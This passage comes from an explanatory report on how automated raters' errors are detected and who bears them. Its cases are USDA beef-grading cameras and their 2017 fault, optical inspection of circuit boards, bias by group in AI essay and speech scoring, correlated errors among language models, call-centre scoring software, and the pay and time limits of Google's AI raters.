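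Graders also review a random selection of carcasses after the employees have finished, which protects against staff taking more care when watched. But the plant may show the graders the camera's data along with the images, so their review isn't necessarily blind.

### What a normal override rate looks like

A rise in overrides is a warning only if someone knows the usual rate, which USDA has measured in two different ways. Until 2015, a grader could override the camera's marbling score only if it differed from the grader's own by 100 degrees. Graders complained that this left too many mistakes uncorrected. Yates (2015), in *Examining the Impact of a Beef Marbling Tolerance of 40*, tested a tighter limit on 7,685 carcasses in four plants. Specialist staff overrode 5.3 per cent of the camera's scores, and 93 per cent of those changes were downward. The override rate ranged from 2.2 to 8.7 per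 cent across the plants.

At June 2015 prices, overrides of 40 degrees or more reduced the value of 1,000 carcasses by about $4,400.

USDA then adopted the new limit and counted overrides in ten plants for six months. *Post Implementation Override Study* (Yates and Horne, 2016) found that ordinary graders had changed only 0.94 per cent of 4.36 million grades. The specialists' rate in the trial was five times as high, even without the tenth of the trial's overrides that were below 40 degrees.

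The cameras are unlikely to have improved that much in a few months. It is more likely that graders working at line speed left many errors uncorrected, or that the specialists found more because finding errors was their whole task. Yates noted that line speed and the monitor's position probably affected the reviewers too.

The override rate also halved during the six months, from 1.63 per cent in the first week to 0.81 per cent in the last. Yates and Horne think that graders were more active at first because they knew USDA was counting. One plant that ran two shifts a day recorded a single upgrade in half a year. At the start of each shift, plants tested the cameras on cards with known marbling values, and the results were almost unrelated to the override rate. The differences therefore seem to come more from the graders and their working conditions than from the cameras.

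A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that a camera is accurate, but a sudden change in the rate can still be informative. A plant that grades 5,000 carcasses a day with an override rate of 0.8 per cent should have about 40 overrides a day, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 55. If the number doubled, a manager could notice within a day or two.

### The camera fault of 2017

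In 2017 Tyson Foods, Cargill and National Beef installed an updated camera, the "Gig E", in nine plants. Nemetz, in *USDA Says Graders Can Override Camera Errors*, reported that these plants handled half of America's cattle fattened for beef. USDA had approved the camera and expected it to give the same results as the old one. The camera launched in February, but the industry commentator Steve Kay dates the start of installation to June.

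Greg Ibach, the responsible under secretary at USDA, wrote that the new camera's performance had led government graders "to override camera grades at a higher rate than normal", according to WLJ's *Changes come to grading cameras* (2017). Packers and feedlots also grew suspicious that summer when some cattle reached Choice and Prime far more often than in the past, according to Drovers' *Cattle Markets Impacted By Camera Grading Inaccuracies*.

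A "sameness test" then compared the new cameras with the old, and USDA concluded that the new ones needed adjusting, according to Drovers' *CAB Insider*. The first adjustment was on October 26 (Kay gives the 27th) and the second on November 9. The new cameras had therefore run on their original settings for up to five months.

In the second round, USDA cut the override tolerance from 40 degrees to 20 at every plant with cameras, whether or not it had the new model. The old limit could have hidden much of a steady error. If a camera read 30 degrees high, a carcass that should score 380 would get 410 and become Choice, and the grader couldn't override it because the gap was under 40. With the spread of scores in the 2015 sample, such a camera would lift about 6 per cent of carcasses from Select to Choice and another 3 per cent from Choice to Prime. The size of the real error in 2017 isn't public,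 but the old limit may be one reason it took months to act on.

The packers disputed USDA's account. Some told Kay that the new cameras were correctly calibrated and had not raised grades, and one said that its percentages had fallen. Cargill later gave a different account, writing that camera grades had always matched the line graders' grades except for two weeks in 2017, when USDA adjusted the cameras downward. Cargill wrote that grading fell by about 10 per cent and that USDA then reversed the change.

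The two weeks in Cargill's account are exactly the time between the two adjustments. Ibach also said that a review of the first adjustment had shown the need for another. The first adjustment may therefore have gone too far, but the cameras could still have been too generous before it. Cargill's account doesn't explain why graders had been overriding the new cameras more often.

The effect on grades is uncertain. One packer predicted that the correction would cut its share of Choice carcasses by five percentage points and its number of Prime carcasses by a quarter, but others told Kay that this wouldn't happen. In the first week, the effect was largest at Kansas plants, with some effect in Nebraska and none in Texas. Grades fell at first, but by January 2018 the share of Prime was unusually high, according to a later column in Drovers' *CAB Insider*. Seasonal changes and a new rule on carcass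 age affected the same figures, so the fault's effect can't be isolated using national averages. Ibach called the fault's impact minor.

Less is known about payments. Drovers' unnamed sources thought producers had received higher premiums while the cameras were grading too high. In 2017, packers paid an average of $11.82 more per hundred pounds for Choice than for Select, or about $95 for an 800-pound carcass. The total extra payment can't be calculated because the number of carcasses that received the wrong grade isn't known.

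In a later case, cameras that Cargill had installed incorrectly at four plants gave the wrong yield grade to 324,824 carcasses between August 2021 and March 2022. According to USDA (2024), the company underpaid sellers by $12.5 million, an average of $39 per carcass. Cargill could calculate and repay the difference because it could correct each carcass's yield grade. USDA began its investigation only after Cargill reported the problem.

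### How circuit boards reach an operator

In automated optical inspection, the plant's test engineers set the limits a soldered joint must meet. They tend to choose strict limits because a needless check costs far less than a missed defect.

As a result, about 99 per cent of the flagged joints in Pfab and Rothering's data were false calls. This doesn't mean the machine was wrong about anywhere near 99 per cent of good joints.

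Suppose a plant makes 1,000 boards a day with 500 joints each. If the machine wrongly flags one good joint in 1,000, it produces about 500 false rejects a day. If it also flags 5 real defects, 99 per cent of its flags are false, even though it correctly passes 99.9 per cent of good joints. With 500 joints on each board, about 39 per cent of good boards (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) will have at least one false flag and go to an operator.

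Numbers like these make it appealing to have a second model clear some of the flags. In this example, a model that just met Pfab and Rothering's targets (40 per cent of false calls removed, 1 per cent of real defects lost) would spare operators 200 checks a day and wrongly clear one real defect about every 20 days.

The operators may well miss more defects than the model does. At the Sandia inspectors' miss rate of 20 to 30 per cent, they would wrongly clear at least one of the 5 flagged defects a day on average, about 20 times as many as the model's target allows. Operators who look closely at a single marked joint may do much better. But only one flag in 100 is real, and people are most likely to miss defects when they are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

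### What the operator can correct

The operator can overrule a false reject and send a real defect for repair. Looking at the board may show that the machine flagged only a shadow or a harmless variation in the solder. The operator can't correct false accepts, because those boards have already moved on. The operator also can't inspect a joint hidden under a chip by eye; that usually takes an X-ray.

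A second operator doesn't necessarily help with missed defects either. On the two-operator line described earlier, the second operator rechecks only the pins that the first calls bad, which prevents unnecessary repairs. But if the first operator clears a real defect, the second never sees it. Having the second operator also recheck a random sample of the cleared pins would show how often this happens.

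Operators' mistakes also get into the data. A flagged joint counts as a false call when an operator judges it sound, so a defect that the operator misses counts as a false call too. This hardly affects the 99 per cent figure. In the example, if operators caught only 5 of 7 real defects among 505 flags, the true share of false calls would be 98.6 per cent. But the measured rate of missed defects could be badly wrong, because 2 of the 7 would be absent from the count. A second model trained on these verdicts would learn to clear the same kinds of defect, and a test against the same verdicts would count those errors as correct.

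Plants have other chances to find a bad joint. An electrical test can catch one that doesn't conduct, but a weak joint may pass and fail months later from heat or vibration. Even if the manufacturer hears that the product failed, it has to trace the failure to one joint on one board.

### The same drift on two production lines

In 2017, the beef cameras began assigning grades that were too high. Graders could notice because they looked at every carcass, including those the camera had marked Choice or Prime. If the optical machine on a circuit-board line began passing boards it should have flagged, it would send fewer boards to the manual station. The operators would have less to do, false calls would probably fall, and the plant would appear to be running better.

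An override rate therefore means different things in the two industries. Operators overrule about 99 per cent of the optical machine's flags, mostly because its limits are deliberately strict, while beef graders change about 1 per cent of the camera's grades. A rise in the operators' override rate, or in the number of flags, can be a sign of a dirty lens, a new batch of parts or a limit that has become too tight, but neither measure reveals a limit that is too loose.

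Beef also has a published standard that the packers don't control, although they dispute how stable it is. The North American Meat Institute complained that after a two-year break in travel during the pandemic, USDA's expert panel graded very differently from both the cameras and the line graders. The institute thought that cattle had improved and that the panel was marking beef down to keep the share of higher grades steady. Cargill wants USDA to measure fat chemically instead. Packers have an interest in higher grades, but a chemical test could help in this kind of dispute by showing whether the cattle or the graders had changed.

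A circuit-board maker can usually change its inspection limits without asking an outside body, so an engineer can respond to a new component the same day. But if the number of flags falls after a change, the maker can't tell from the count alone whether the machine is making fewer false rejects or missing more faults.

### What plant records can show

Plants with beef cameras used to send USDA summary figures, which could reveal a problem but were too coarse to show its cause. Since 2024, USDA has required a record for every carcass by 10 a.m. the next working day, including the ID numbers of the camera, its operator and the grader. USDA can use these records to tell whether every grader has started overriding one camera, probably because of the camera or its placement, or whether one grader is overriding every camera and may need retraining. With such records in 2017, USDA could have compared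 the old and new cameras within days.

Good records still depend on what people enter. The North American Meat Institute pointed out in 2023 that graders didn't consistently use the touchscreens and sometimes called out an override instead of entering it. Overrides can also have causes other than the camera. According to Cargill, a grader can take a camera out of use after downgrading 10 per cent or more of the carcasses in one turn on the line, even if the problem is stray fat or a bad cut.

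The records also don't show errors that the grader accepted. A grader who sees 410 on the screen may lean towards that figure, and the database will show only that the two agreed. To find such errors, USDA would need another expert to score some carcasses without seeing either result, much as it does when testing a newly installed camera.

Circuit-board records can show how many joints the machine flagged, how many the operators cleared and which parts cause the most trouble, but not how many faults the machine passed. A plant could copy the beef industry's use of marbling cards by running a few boards with known defects through the machine at the start of each shift. That would quickly reveal whether someone had loosened a limit too far to catch those kinds of defect. It would reveal little about faults nobody had thought to put on a test board, so the plant would still need to inspect a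 random sample of passed boards by other means.

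## Who bears the errors

When a camera grades beef too high, the buyer loses money, and when it grades too low, the seller does. An average error rate doesn't show which of them is losing or whether the same people lose every time, so two raters can be equally accurate overall and still do very different harm.

### How equal accuracy can hide unequal errors

Suppose two machines each pass or fail 10,000 essays, a tenth of them by people writing in their second language. Both machines are right 95 per cent of the time.

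| | Essays | Errors by machine A | Errors by machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language writers | 1,000 | 50 (95% right) | 200 (80% right) |
| Other writers | 9,000 | 450 (95% right) | 300 (96.7% right) |
| All | 10,000 | 500 (95% right) | 500 (95% right) |

Second-language writers produce a tenth of the essays but receive 40 per cent of machine B's wrong verdicts, which makes them six times as likely as other writers to be misjudged. A random audit sample of 300 essays would contain only about 30 by second-language writers, so the estimate of B's accuracy for them would typically be off by about 7 percentage points. Checking 200 essays from that group would cut the typical error to just under 3 points.

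The direction of the errors matters too. If B wrongly fails 100 second-language writers and wrongly passes another 100, the group's pass rate is correct, even though 100 people were denied a pass they had earned. If B wrongly fails all 200, the pass rate falls by 20 percentage points. Comparing average scores would reveal the problem only in the second case.

Even a machine that makes the same error on everyone can harm one group more. Suppose it takes three marks off every British university essay. A 66 becomes a 63 and stays an upper second, but a 61 becomes a 58 and falls to a lower second. If 30 per cent of one group's marks lie between 60 and 62, and only 10 per cent of another's, the first group loses upper seconds at three times the rate of the second.

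Groups also tend to produce different kinds of items. If a machine is bad at scoring very short answers and pupils who are learning English write more of them, those pupils will get more wrong scores, even though the machine doesn't respond to their language itself.

### The Texas results by group

The Texas Education Agency has published one of the largest checks of this kind. It compared engine and human scores in the 2024 random sample for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White pupils, pupils from low-income families, and "emergent bilingual" pupils, who are still learning English. The engine met all the criteria in 166 of the 168 comparisons, which covered 24 questions for each of the seven groups. In the other two, exact agreement was too low on a two-point question for boys and on a two-point question, possibly the same one, for emergent bilingual pupils.

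The differences between groups were small. For each type of question, the engine's average score was within 0.05 standard deviations of the human average in every group. On the essay total for ideas, the engine matched the human score exactly for 57 per cent of emergent bilingual pupils and 51 per cent of White pupils, perhaps because more of the emergent bilingual pupils' essays got a zero, which is easy to agree on. Each group had at least 3,600 answers to every question, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a large gap.

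This is good evidence that the engine scores these groups much as the human scorers do. The evidence doesn't cover Asian pupils or pupils with disabilities, and it covers the other groups only one at a time, so a problem specific to, say, Black boys who are learning English could go unnoticed.

The comparison also leaves out essays that got an automatic zero, and the rules for assigning those zeros probably affect some groups more than others. In English I, the random sample contained 12,704 emergent bilingual pupils' answers to the two-point question but only 10,117 of their essays, or 20 per cent fewer. For other pupils, the difference was 8 per cent. Texas draws the sample after applying the rules, so the rules most likely removed a much larger share of emergent bilingual pupils' essays.

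### When the human scores share the bias

The larger problem is that the scoring engine may have learned the human scorers' biases. If both take half a point off essays that contain features of African American English, comparing their scores by group will not reveal the bias.

In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score about 5,200 essays by American pupils. Its average scores were close to the human ones in every group. Both GPT-4o and the human scorers rated Asian pupils above Black pupils, GPT-4o by 0.71 standard deviations. The gap may reflect real differences in writing, which unequal schooling could explain, or a bias common to both sets of scores. Burleigh and colleagues suggest comparing pupils whose work is of equal quality. But if human scores are the measure of quality, that comparison can reveal only bias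 that GPT-4o has added.

According to NextShark's *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading*, an ETS study found that GPT-4o scored about 13,000 essays 0.9 points lower than people did on average, but 1.1 points lower for Asian American pupils, whose average fell from 4.3 to 3.2. The Hechinger Report noted that these pupils were the strongest writers in the set, and that GPT-4o gave only three perfect 6s where people had given 732. A machine that marked everyone down and shrank the differences between essays by a third would produce the same averages (2.8 overall and 3.2 for Asian Americans) without responding to ethnicity. Comparing GPT-4o's scores across ethnic groups for essays that people scored the same would test this explanation. Even if it is right, a group with many strong writers still loses more points on average.

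One way round the shared-bias problem is to change the style of an answer while keeping its content. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 good answers in maths, programming and essay writing. They made versions of each with grammar errors, informal language or phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The models Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 scored every version out of 10, with instructions to ignore style.

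| Points lost on essays | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

There was little or no penalty for style in maths and programming, where the largest statistically significant one was 0.40 points, for non-native phrasing in maths. The models penalised style in the essays despite explicit instructions not to. But there were only 20 essays, the researchers wrote all the versions themselves, and a rewritten argument may lose some clarity along with its formality. Both models are also old. Style alone can probably move a score, but the experiment doesn't show how much real students lose.

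There is less evidence on dialect. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), five of six models preferred a standard English continuation to a real tweet in African American English. This preference could easily carry over into essay scores, but the experiment didn't involve scoring.

### First language

The largest recent test of automated essay scoring by first language found equal accuracy but unequal errors across language groups. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 3 that had learned from 480 human-scored essays. The model scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test, 1,100 from each of 11 language groups, and Gayed compared the results with the low, medium and high bands human raters had assigned.

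Overall agreement was between 76 and 80 per cent for every group, but the errors differed greatly between groups. Gemma put 86 per cent of German speakers' high-band essays in the right band and only 52 per cent of Japanese speakers'. For medium-band essays, it got 64 per cent right for German speakers and 92 per cent for Japanese speakers. Within each band, Gemma tended to score German speakers higher (0.55 standard deviations above average) and Japanese and Korean speakers lower (0.34 below).

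Gayed ruled out one explanation, since groups with more essays in the training set didn't get higher scores. The model may instead respond to features of language that shouldn't count, or the German speakers' essays may have been better than others in the same band, since each band covers a wide range. The second explanation fits the data well. The four groups with positive offsets (German, French, Hindi and Spanish) also had the largest shares of high-band essays, and the four with the most negative offsets had the smallest. A group of stronger writers will usually have more essays near the top of each band. Settling the question would require the original half-point scores, but the public data contain only the bands.

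Studies of pupils learning English in school found smaller effects. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested three language models and an older engine called PEG on 541 essays by third and fourth graders. GPT-4o's agreement with a human rater (kappa) was 0.67 for English learners and 0.74 for other pupils, while PEG's was 0.69 and 0.80. Kappa can be lower for a group simply because its scores vary less. The language models' average errors were not significantly larger for English learners, but PEG's were, by about 0.7 points on a scale from 6 to 30. Once Huang and Wilson controlled for the human score, English-learner status explained only another 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in the language models' errors.

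Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o predict each writer's first-language background and, in a separate session, score the essay. On some topics, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had predicted their background correctly. The model may penalise writers it identifies as non-native, but recognisably non-native essays probably also contain more unusual language, which may itself make them harder to score. The samples were also small, with 60 or fewer non-native writers on five of the six topics.

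*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French certificates, found no overall bias by gender, language or task. A small bias by language and task appeared only among essays on which the human raters agreed weakly. The amount of training data may also matter. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found no machine bias in science scoring when the data included about 1,000 or more English learners, but possible problems when it included only about 200.

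### Accents

Many machines that score speech work from an automatic transcript, so transcription errors can also affect their scores. Major transcription systems make far more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), and some companies use such transcripts to score job interviews. A fluent candidate could lose marks for words that the software got wrong. How often this happens depends on the scoring, since a few wrong words may not change the result.

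In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) examined two machines that grade spoken English, one using only a transcript and the other also using the recording. For each machine, they identified a pattern in its internal calculations that separated, for example, Dutch speakers from everyone else. They then worked out whether strengthening that pattern would change the score. On their measure, 1 means no effect, a value below 1 means that strengthening the pattern would raise the score, and a value above 1 means that it would lower it.

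The machine that had the recording contained much more information about speakers' first language than the transcript-only machine, but its scores seemed to depend on that information very little. Where the information was clearest, the values were 0.96 for Dutch speakers and 1.00 for Gujarati speakers, compared with 0.52 and 1.10 for the transcript-only machine. Dutch speakers scored higher than average in the data and Gujarati speakers lower, so those values may partly reflect real differences in ability.

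The near-null result for the first machine is weaker than it looks, because its values for proficiency were also close to 1. At the last stage Labroo and colleagues analysed, the value for being a Dutch speaker was 0.89, the same as for having reached upper-intermediate English. The firmer finding is that a machine can contain information about someone's accent without necessarily using it to set the score.

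Other tests by accent are too small to support firm conclusions. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, the correlation between machine and human scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 across language groups of 4 to 20 speakers. If the true correlation were 0.80 for everyone, samples of ten speakers would typically give correlations from about 0.35 to 0.95, so chance could explain nearly all of that range. *VIBE* (2026), a test of models that respond to speech, found accent bias in two sets of recordings. The bias was smallest when the models reviewed job candidates and largest when they gave advice.

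### When one machine repeats the same mistake

Human raters have prejudices too, but not all the same ones. A student whose essay goes to a harsh marker this term may get a generous one next term. Suppose individual markers' errors have a standard deviation of 5 marks. Over ten essays with different markers, the typical error in the student's average falls to about 1.6 marks. If one machine marks all ten and takes 3 marks off each because of the student's style, the average is 3 marks too low. Human markers can also share a bias, especially if they have had the same training, and shared bias doesn't average out either.

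The harm can be greater when many organisations use the same machine, because a job applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software will be rejected by the next employer's too. Using different models reduces this risk, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the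 company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody had announced any connection between them.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would cluster on them too. A faulty answer key also makes errors look shared, since good models will agree on a right answer that the key counts as wrong. On the Cambridge project's essays, three newer models erred in the same direction 63 per cent of the time, but each essay had only one human mark, so an eccentric mark would have made all three appear wrong together. The models probably do share errors, but these figures may overstate how much.

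Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring for the same job at 20 firms, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. When all the firms used one model, 75 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. When each firm picked a model at random, the figure fell to about 20 per cent. Completely random rankings would have cut it to 0.3 per cent, but that is not a sensible target, because good recruiters should agree that some applicants are unsuitable.

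### Using a second model as a check

Many organisations will be tempted to have one model check another and send only the disagreements to a person. Suppose two models each get 500 of 10,000 pass/fail verdicts wrong. The table compares what happens when their errors are unrelated with what happens when they share half their errors.

| | Unrelated errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements sent to a person | 950 | 500 |
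| First model's errors among them | 475 | 250 |
| Errors on which the models agree | 25 | 250 |

When both models make the same errors, they disagree less often, so the system looks more reliable and costs less to run, but ten times as many errors get through. The number of disagreements therefore doesn't measure how well the check works. People can find the shared errors only by independently rating some of the items on which the models agree. If both models misunderstand the same accent or dialect, the errors will also fall mostly on the people who speak it.

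Kim and colleagues found that models used to judge other models overrated less accurate ones, because the judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. The judges also underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking their correct answers wrong. Gao and colleagues cite shared errors among models as one reason to have people audit some of the ratings.

### Who can seek correction

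Some people find it harder than others to get a wrong rating changed. They have to know that they have been rated, see the rating alongside the work, and understand the standard well enough to suspect a mistake. They may also need money. A Texas district can risk the rescoring fee on hundreds of tests, while a parent with little money or English may not know that a rescore is possible. A teacher in Lowell found the Massachusetts fault by comparing scores with essays, which a rejected job applicant usually can't do. Firms that sell cattle or buy circuit boards are often better placed because they can measure the goods themselves and rely on a contract.

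Unequal access to appeals also distorts what the organisation learns about its errors. Suppose all of machine B's 500 errors are false rejects, and 20 per cent of the wrongly rejected first-language writers appeal, compared with 5 per cent of the second-language writers. If every appeal succeeds, the organisation corrects 60 errors for the first group and 10 for the second. Second-language writers suffered 40 per cent of the errors but receive only 14 per cent of the corrections. A developer who used successful appeals to decide what to fix would wrongly start with the errors affecting first-language writers.

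An organisation can avoid this by looking for errors itself instead of waiting for complaints. Texas's automatic rescoring does so, but only for pupils just short of a performance level.

### Are machine errors easier to repair?

Defenders of machine scoring can reply that a consistent error is much easier to find and repair than the scattered errors of thousands of people. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose individual scoring errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, and an auditor wants to measure a bias between two groups to within about 0.1 points. That takes roughly 200 essays from each group, or 400 ratings for one machine. Finding out which of 2,000 human scorers have such a bias would take 800,000. (Measuring the scorers' average bias would take far fewer, but wouldn't show whom to retrain.)

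Machines are also easier to experiment on. Jadhav and colleagues could have each model score the same answer written in four styles, whereas a human marker would soon notice the repetition. An organisation can also repair a machine and rerun it on all the old work, which it cannot do with temporary scorers who have left. Texas, for example, retrained its engine and rescored every answer.

More or better data can sometimes reduce bias. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) trained a scoring model on essays by American pupils, nearly half of them White. Its agreement with human scores was 0.84 for White pupils and about 0.81 for the other groups. They then had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write extra essays in the style of the smaller groups, and found that adding these to the training data could reduce the bias, even when the GPT models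 had misidentified the original writers' ethnicity.

But a repairable error stays in place until somebody finds it, and finding it is often harder than repairing it. Many organisations don't record first language or ethnicity, so they can't compare groups. The result can also depend on the audit method. When Labroo and colleagues tried a second technique on the transcript-only machine, the value for Dutch speakers moved from 0.52 to 0.92, so an auditor who used only the second technique might have concluded that first language hardly mattered.

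Some repairs also fail or create new problems. Telling the models to ignore style didn't stop them from penalising it. Adding a fixed number of points for Japanese speakers would make scores depend openly on first language, and would give too many points to anyone whose essay the machine had scored correctly. Statistical corrections based on a human audit, such as Gao and colleagues', can give the right average for a group without showing which members got the wrong score, so correcting those scores means rating each essay again.

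The argument that a machine's errors can be repaired is strongest for errors that people can recognise once they look, such as a badly calibrated camera or a failure to understand an accent. It is weakest when the human scores contain the same bias, because retraining the machine on them would put the error back. Repair helps people the machine has already misjudged only if the organisation has kept their work and is willing to change past decisions.

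## What workers report

The people best placed to notice a machine's errors are often those whose work it rates, such as call-centre agents, and those who handle what it can't, such as content moderators and the contractors who rated Google's AI answers. They can also describe things that accuracy tests leave out, such as how many minutes a reviewer gets for a three-hour video. But most of these accounts come from people who chose to speak, often through a union.

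### How software scores every call

Scoring software first records and transcribes the call. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023), a study for the Austrian research group Cracked Labs, reconstructs the next steps from several thousand pages of documentation, mostly from the vendor Genesys. One function searches the transcript for set phrases, for example to check that the agent gave the required greeting and didn't say "calm down". Another scores words by how pleasant their associations are, so "great" may add points and "ridiculous" may subtract them.

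The second function also counts the customer's words. In one sample report, the agent scored +27 and the customer −30, so the call's total was −3, although the agent seems to have been calming an angry caller. A supervisor can see such scores while listening to the recording and filling in an evaluation form. In newer systems, a language model can fill in the form instead, which makes it practical to score every call.

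Christl's sources show what the software could do in 2023. They don't show which functions employers switched on.

### What agents say it gets wrong

Kaizo's *Why Some Agents Actually Prefer Being Scored by AI* has the most detailed list of complaints, paraphrased from online forum posts. Agents say they lose points for phrases they did say, for saying them in the wrong order and for noise on the customer's line. If the customer hangs up early, everything the agent should have said at the end scores zero. On a form with 20 equally weighted items, four of them about closing the call, a faultless agent would then get 80 per cent.

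One agent claimed to deliver a required sales pitch on about 95 per cent of calls but got credit for it on 70 per cent. If the agent's estimate is right, and the machine never gave credit for a missing pitch, the machine missed about a quarter of the pitches the agent delivered. Someone could check this in an afternoon by listening to a random sample of the calls that got no credit.

Kaizo doesn't link to the posts, and it sells a scoring product meant to avoid these faults, so its list is weak evidence on its own. Other sources give it some support. Christl found that Genesys's own documentation warns that some of its example keywords are too short or simple to detect well, and notes that the software may not reliably recognise some regional dialects. In a statement for the Communications Workers of America (CWA), Ameenah Salaam wrote that members often found tools for scoring tone, pace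 and use of the script ineffective, and that workers of colour had raised concerns about discrimination.

Agents change how they speak to customers to suit the software. Kaizo reports that some repeat a caller's name four times so that the software will register it. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) quotes a worker in Greece with a similar complaint: "you are meant to please the system".

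### Whether agents can see and dispute a score

Genesys's software has a page where agents can read their completed evaluations, so the technology allows employers to share them. But a score isn't much help if nobody can explain it. Some agents in the forums said they were coached weekly on scores that their own supervisors couldn't break down.

One team could contest its four human evaluations a month but had no way to contest the automated ones. Some countries give people a legal right to human review of certain automated decisions, but a worker needs to know what the machine got wrong to use that right well.

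Disputes with human evaluators don't always go well either. According to Kaizo, some employers allow only three appeals a month, and one agent who won an appeal got the evaluation back with a lower score and eight newly discovered errors. Texas never lowers a school test score on review, and employers could easily adopt the same rule.

### Pay and dismissal

Dencik and colleagues interviewed 34 workers at BT in Britain and at the outsourcing company Teleperformance in Britain and Greece. At Teleperformance in Greece, a worker's bonus depended on automatic statistics and two evaluations a week. Managers there also used performance data to compile league tables. A BT worker described an older colleague whose calls took longer because he listened to the customer before starting on the paperwork. The company eventually "managed out" this colleague.

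Many of the workers blamed managers more than technology. Some supervisors ignored a break that ran a minute over, while others used the record of it against people they disliked. One worker said a contact in human resources had admitted that managers would "find some way on the system to work you out". The interviews took place in 2022 and early 2023, and most of the complaints concern timing and supervisors' evaluations, so they offer little evidence about the accuracy of today's language models. They do suggest that the same score can do much more harm under some managers than others.

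Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* found a similar difference between employers. When employers used machine feedback only for coaching, workers could follow the suggestions that made sense and ignore the rest. But if the feedback fed directly into performance evaluations, they often didn't account for the circumstances of the call, which made the results more arbitrary.

Scoring every call also gives an employer far more evidence against anyone it wants to dismiss. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), Sean O'Brady, who studies call centres at McMaster University, says managers can now use machine transcripts to find every error a person makes. Suppose an agent takes 11,000 calls a year and makes a serious mistake in one call out of 200. Evaluators reviewing 5 per cent of the calls will find about 3 mistakes, while a machine reviewing all of them could find 55. The agent's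 work is the same in both cases, but 55 mistakes look much worse in a disciplinary hearing unless the employer also reports the 10,945 calls without one.

O'Brady says arbitrators often don't recognise such a search as targeted. Some unions have won limits on these searches. One agreement forbids managers from using keyword searches to track calls, and in cases O'Brady's team examined in Germany and Italy, employers could monitor teams but not individuals.

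### Agents who prefer the machine

A minority of the agents in Kaizo's account like automated scoring, mainly because a machine has no personal grudge against them. Their preference is reasonable, since posts on the same forums describe two human reviewers who gave one conversation 60 and 85 because they disagreed about what counted as empathy, and a reviewer who always seemed to pick an agent's worst call of the month.

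These agents also tended to have written criteria and a supervisor who could overturn the score. One agent who lost points for saying a required phrase at the wrong time could at least see what to change. She moved the closing earlier in the call and returned to full marks. It is less clear whether customers got better service, and another agent admitted that the team had simply learned which words to use. Even some agents who were pleased with their higher scores expected management to raise the targets in response.

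### What volunteers' accounts can establish

None of this shows how many agents like or dislike machine scoring, because people with a grievance have more reason to post about it. If 20 per cent of a workforce is unhappy, and unhappy workers are five times as likely as others to answer a survey, they will make up 56 per cent of the answers.

Recruiting through unions can distort the results further. Equitable Growth (2026) describes an American survey in which union members were 33 per cent more likely than other workers to report regular automated monitoring. Their employers may monitor them more, or they may be more aware of the monitoring.

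Workers who volunteer their accounts can still establish that something happens. If one agent shows that a machine took points off for omitting a sentence that is audible on the recording, the fault is real, even if that agent is unusual. Similar accounts from workers at several unconnected employers make it less likely that one bad manager is to blame. Workers can also reveal instructions and pay rules that a comparison of human and machine scores would miss, and an employer's records can often confirm these.

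### The people who rated Google's answers

Google pays outside companies to supply *raters*, people who judge search results and AI answers. Some compare two versions of the search results side by side, while others check a chatbot's answers for accuracy, tone and relevance. In 2023, Google began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees or experience in fields such as teaching and writing. One supplier, GlobalLogic, eventually hired as many as 2,000, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), which draws on reporting by WIRED. GlobalLogic's own super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work.

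The fullest account of the working conditions is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union for Google staff and contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. The two groups surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, and these respondents worked for 28 suppliers, not all of which served Google, so the percentages don't describe Google's raters in particular.

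Median pay in the survey was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for waiting time. Eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce the median worker's effective pay to under $12 an hour.

Time limits affect the ratings more directly. Some 69 per cent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One rater at the supplier Telus described getting five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. A rater who took ten minutes would be paid for only five. Another Telus rater reported earning $14 an hour, and at that rate, taking twice the allotted time would reduce pay to $7 an hour, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25.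 Careful raters therefore lose money. The experiment with pathologists suggests that hurried reviewers also rely more on the machine's answer.

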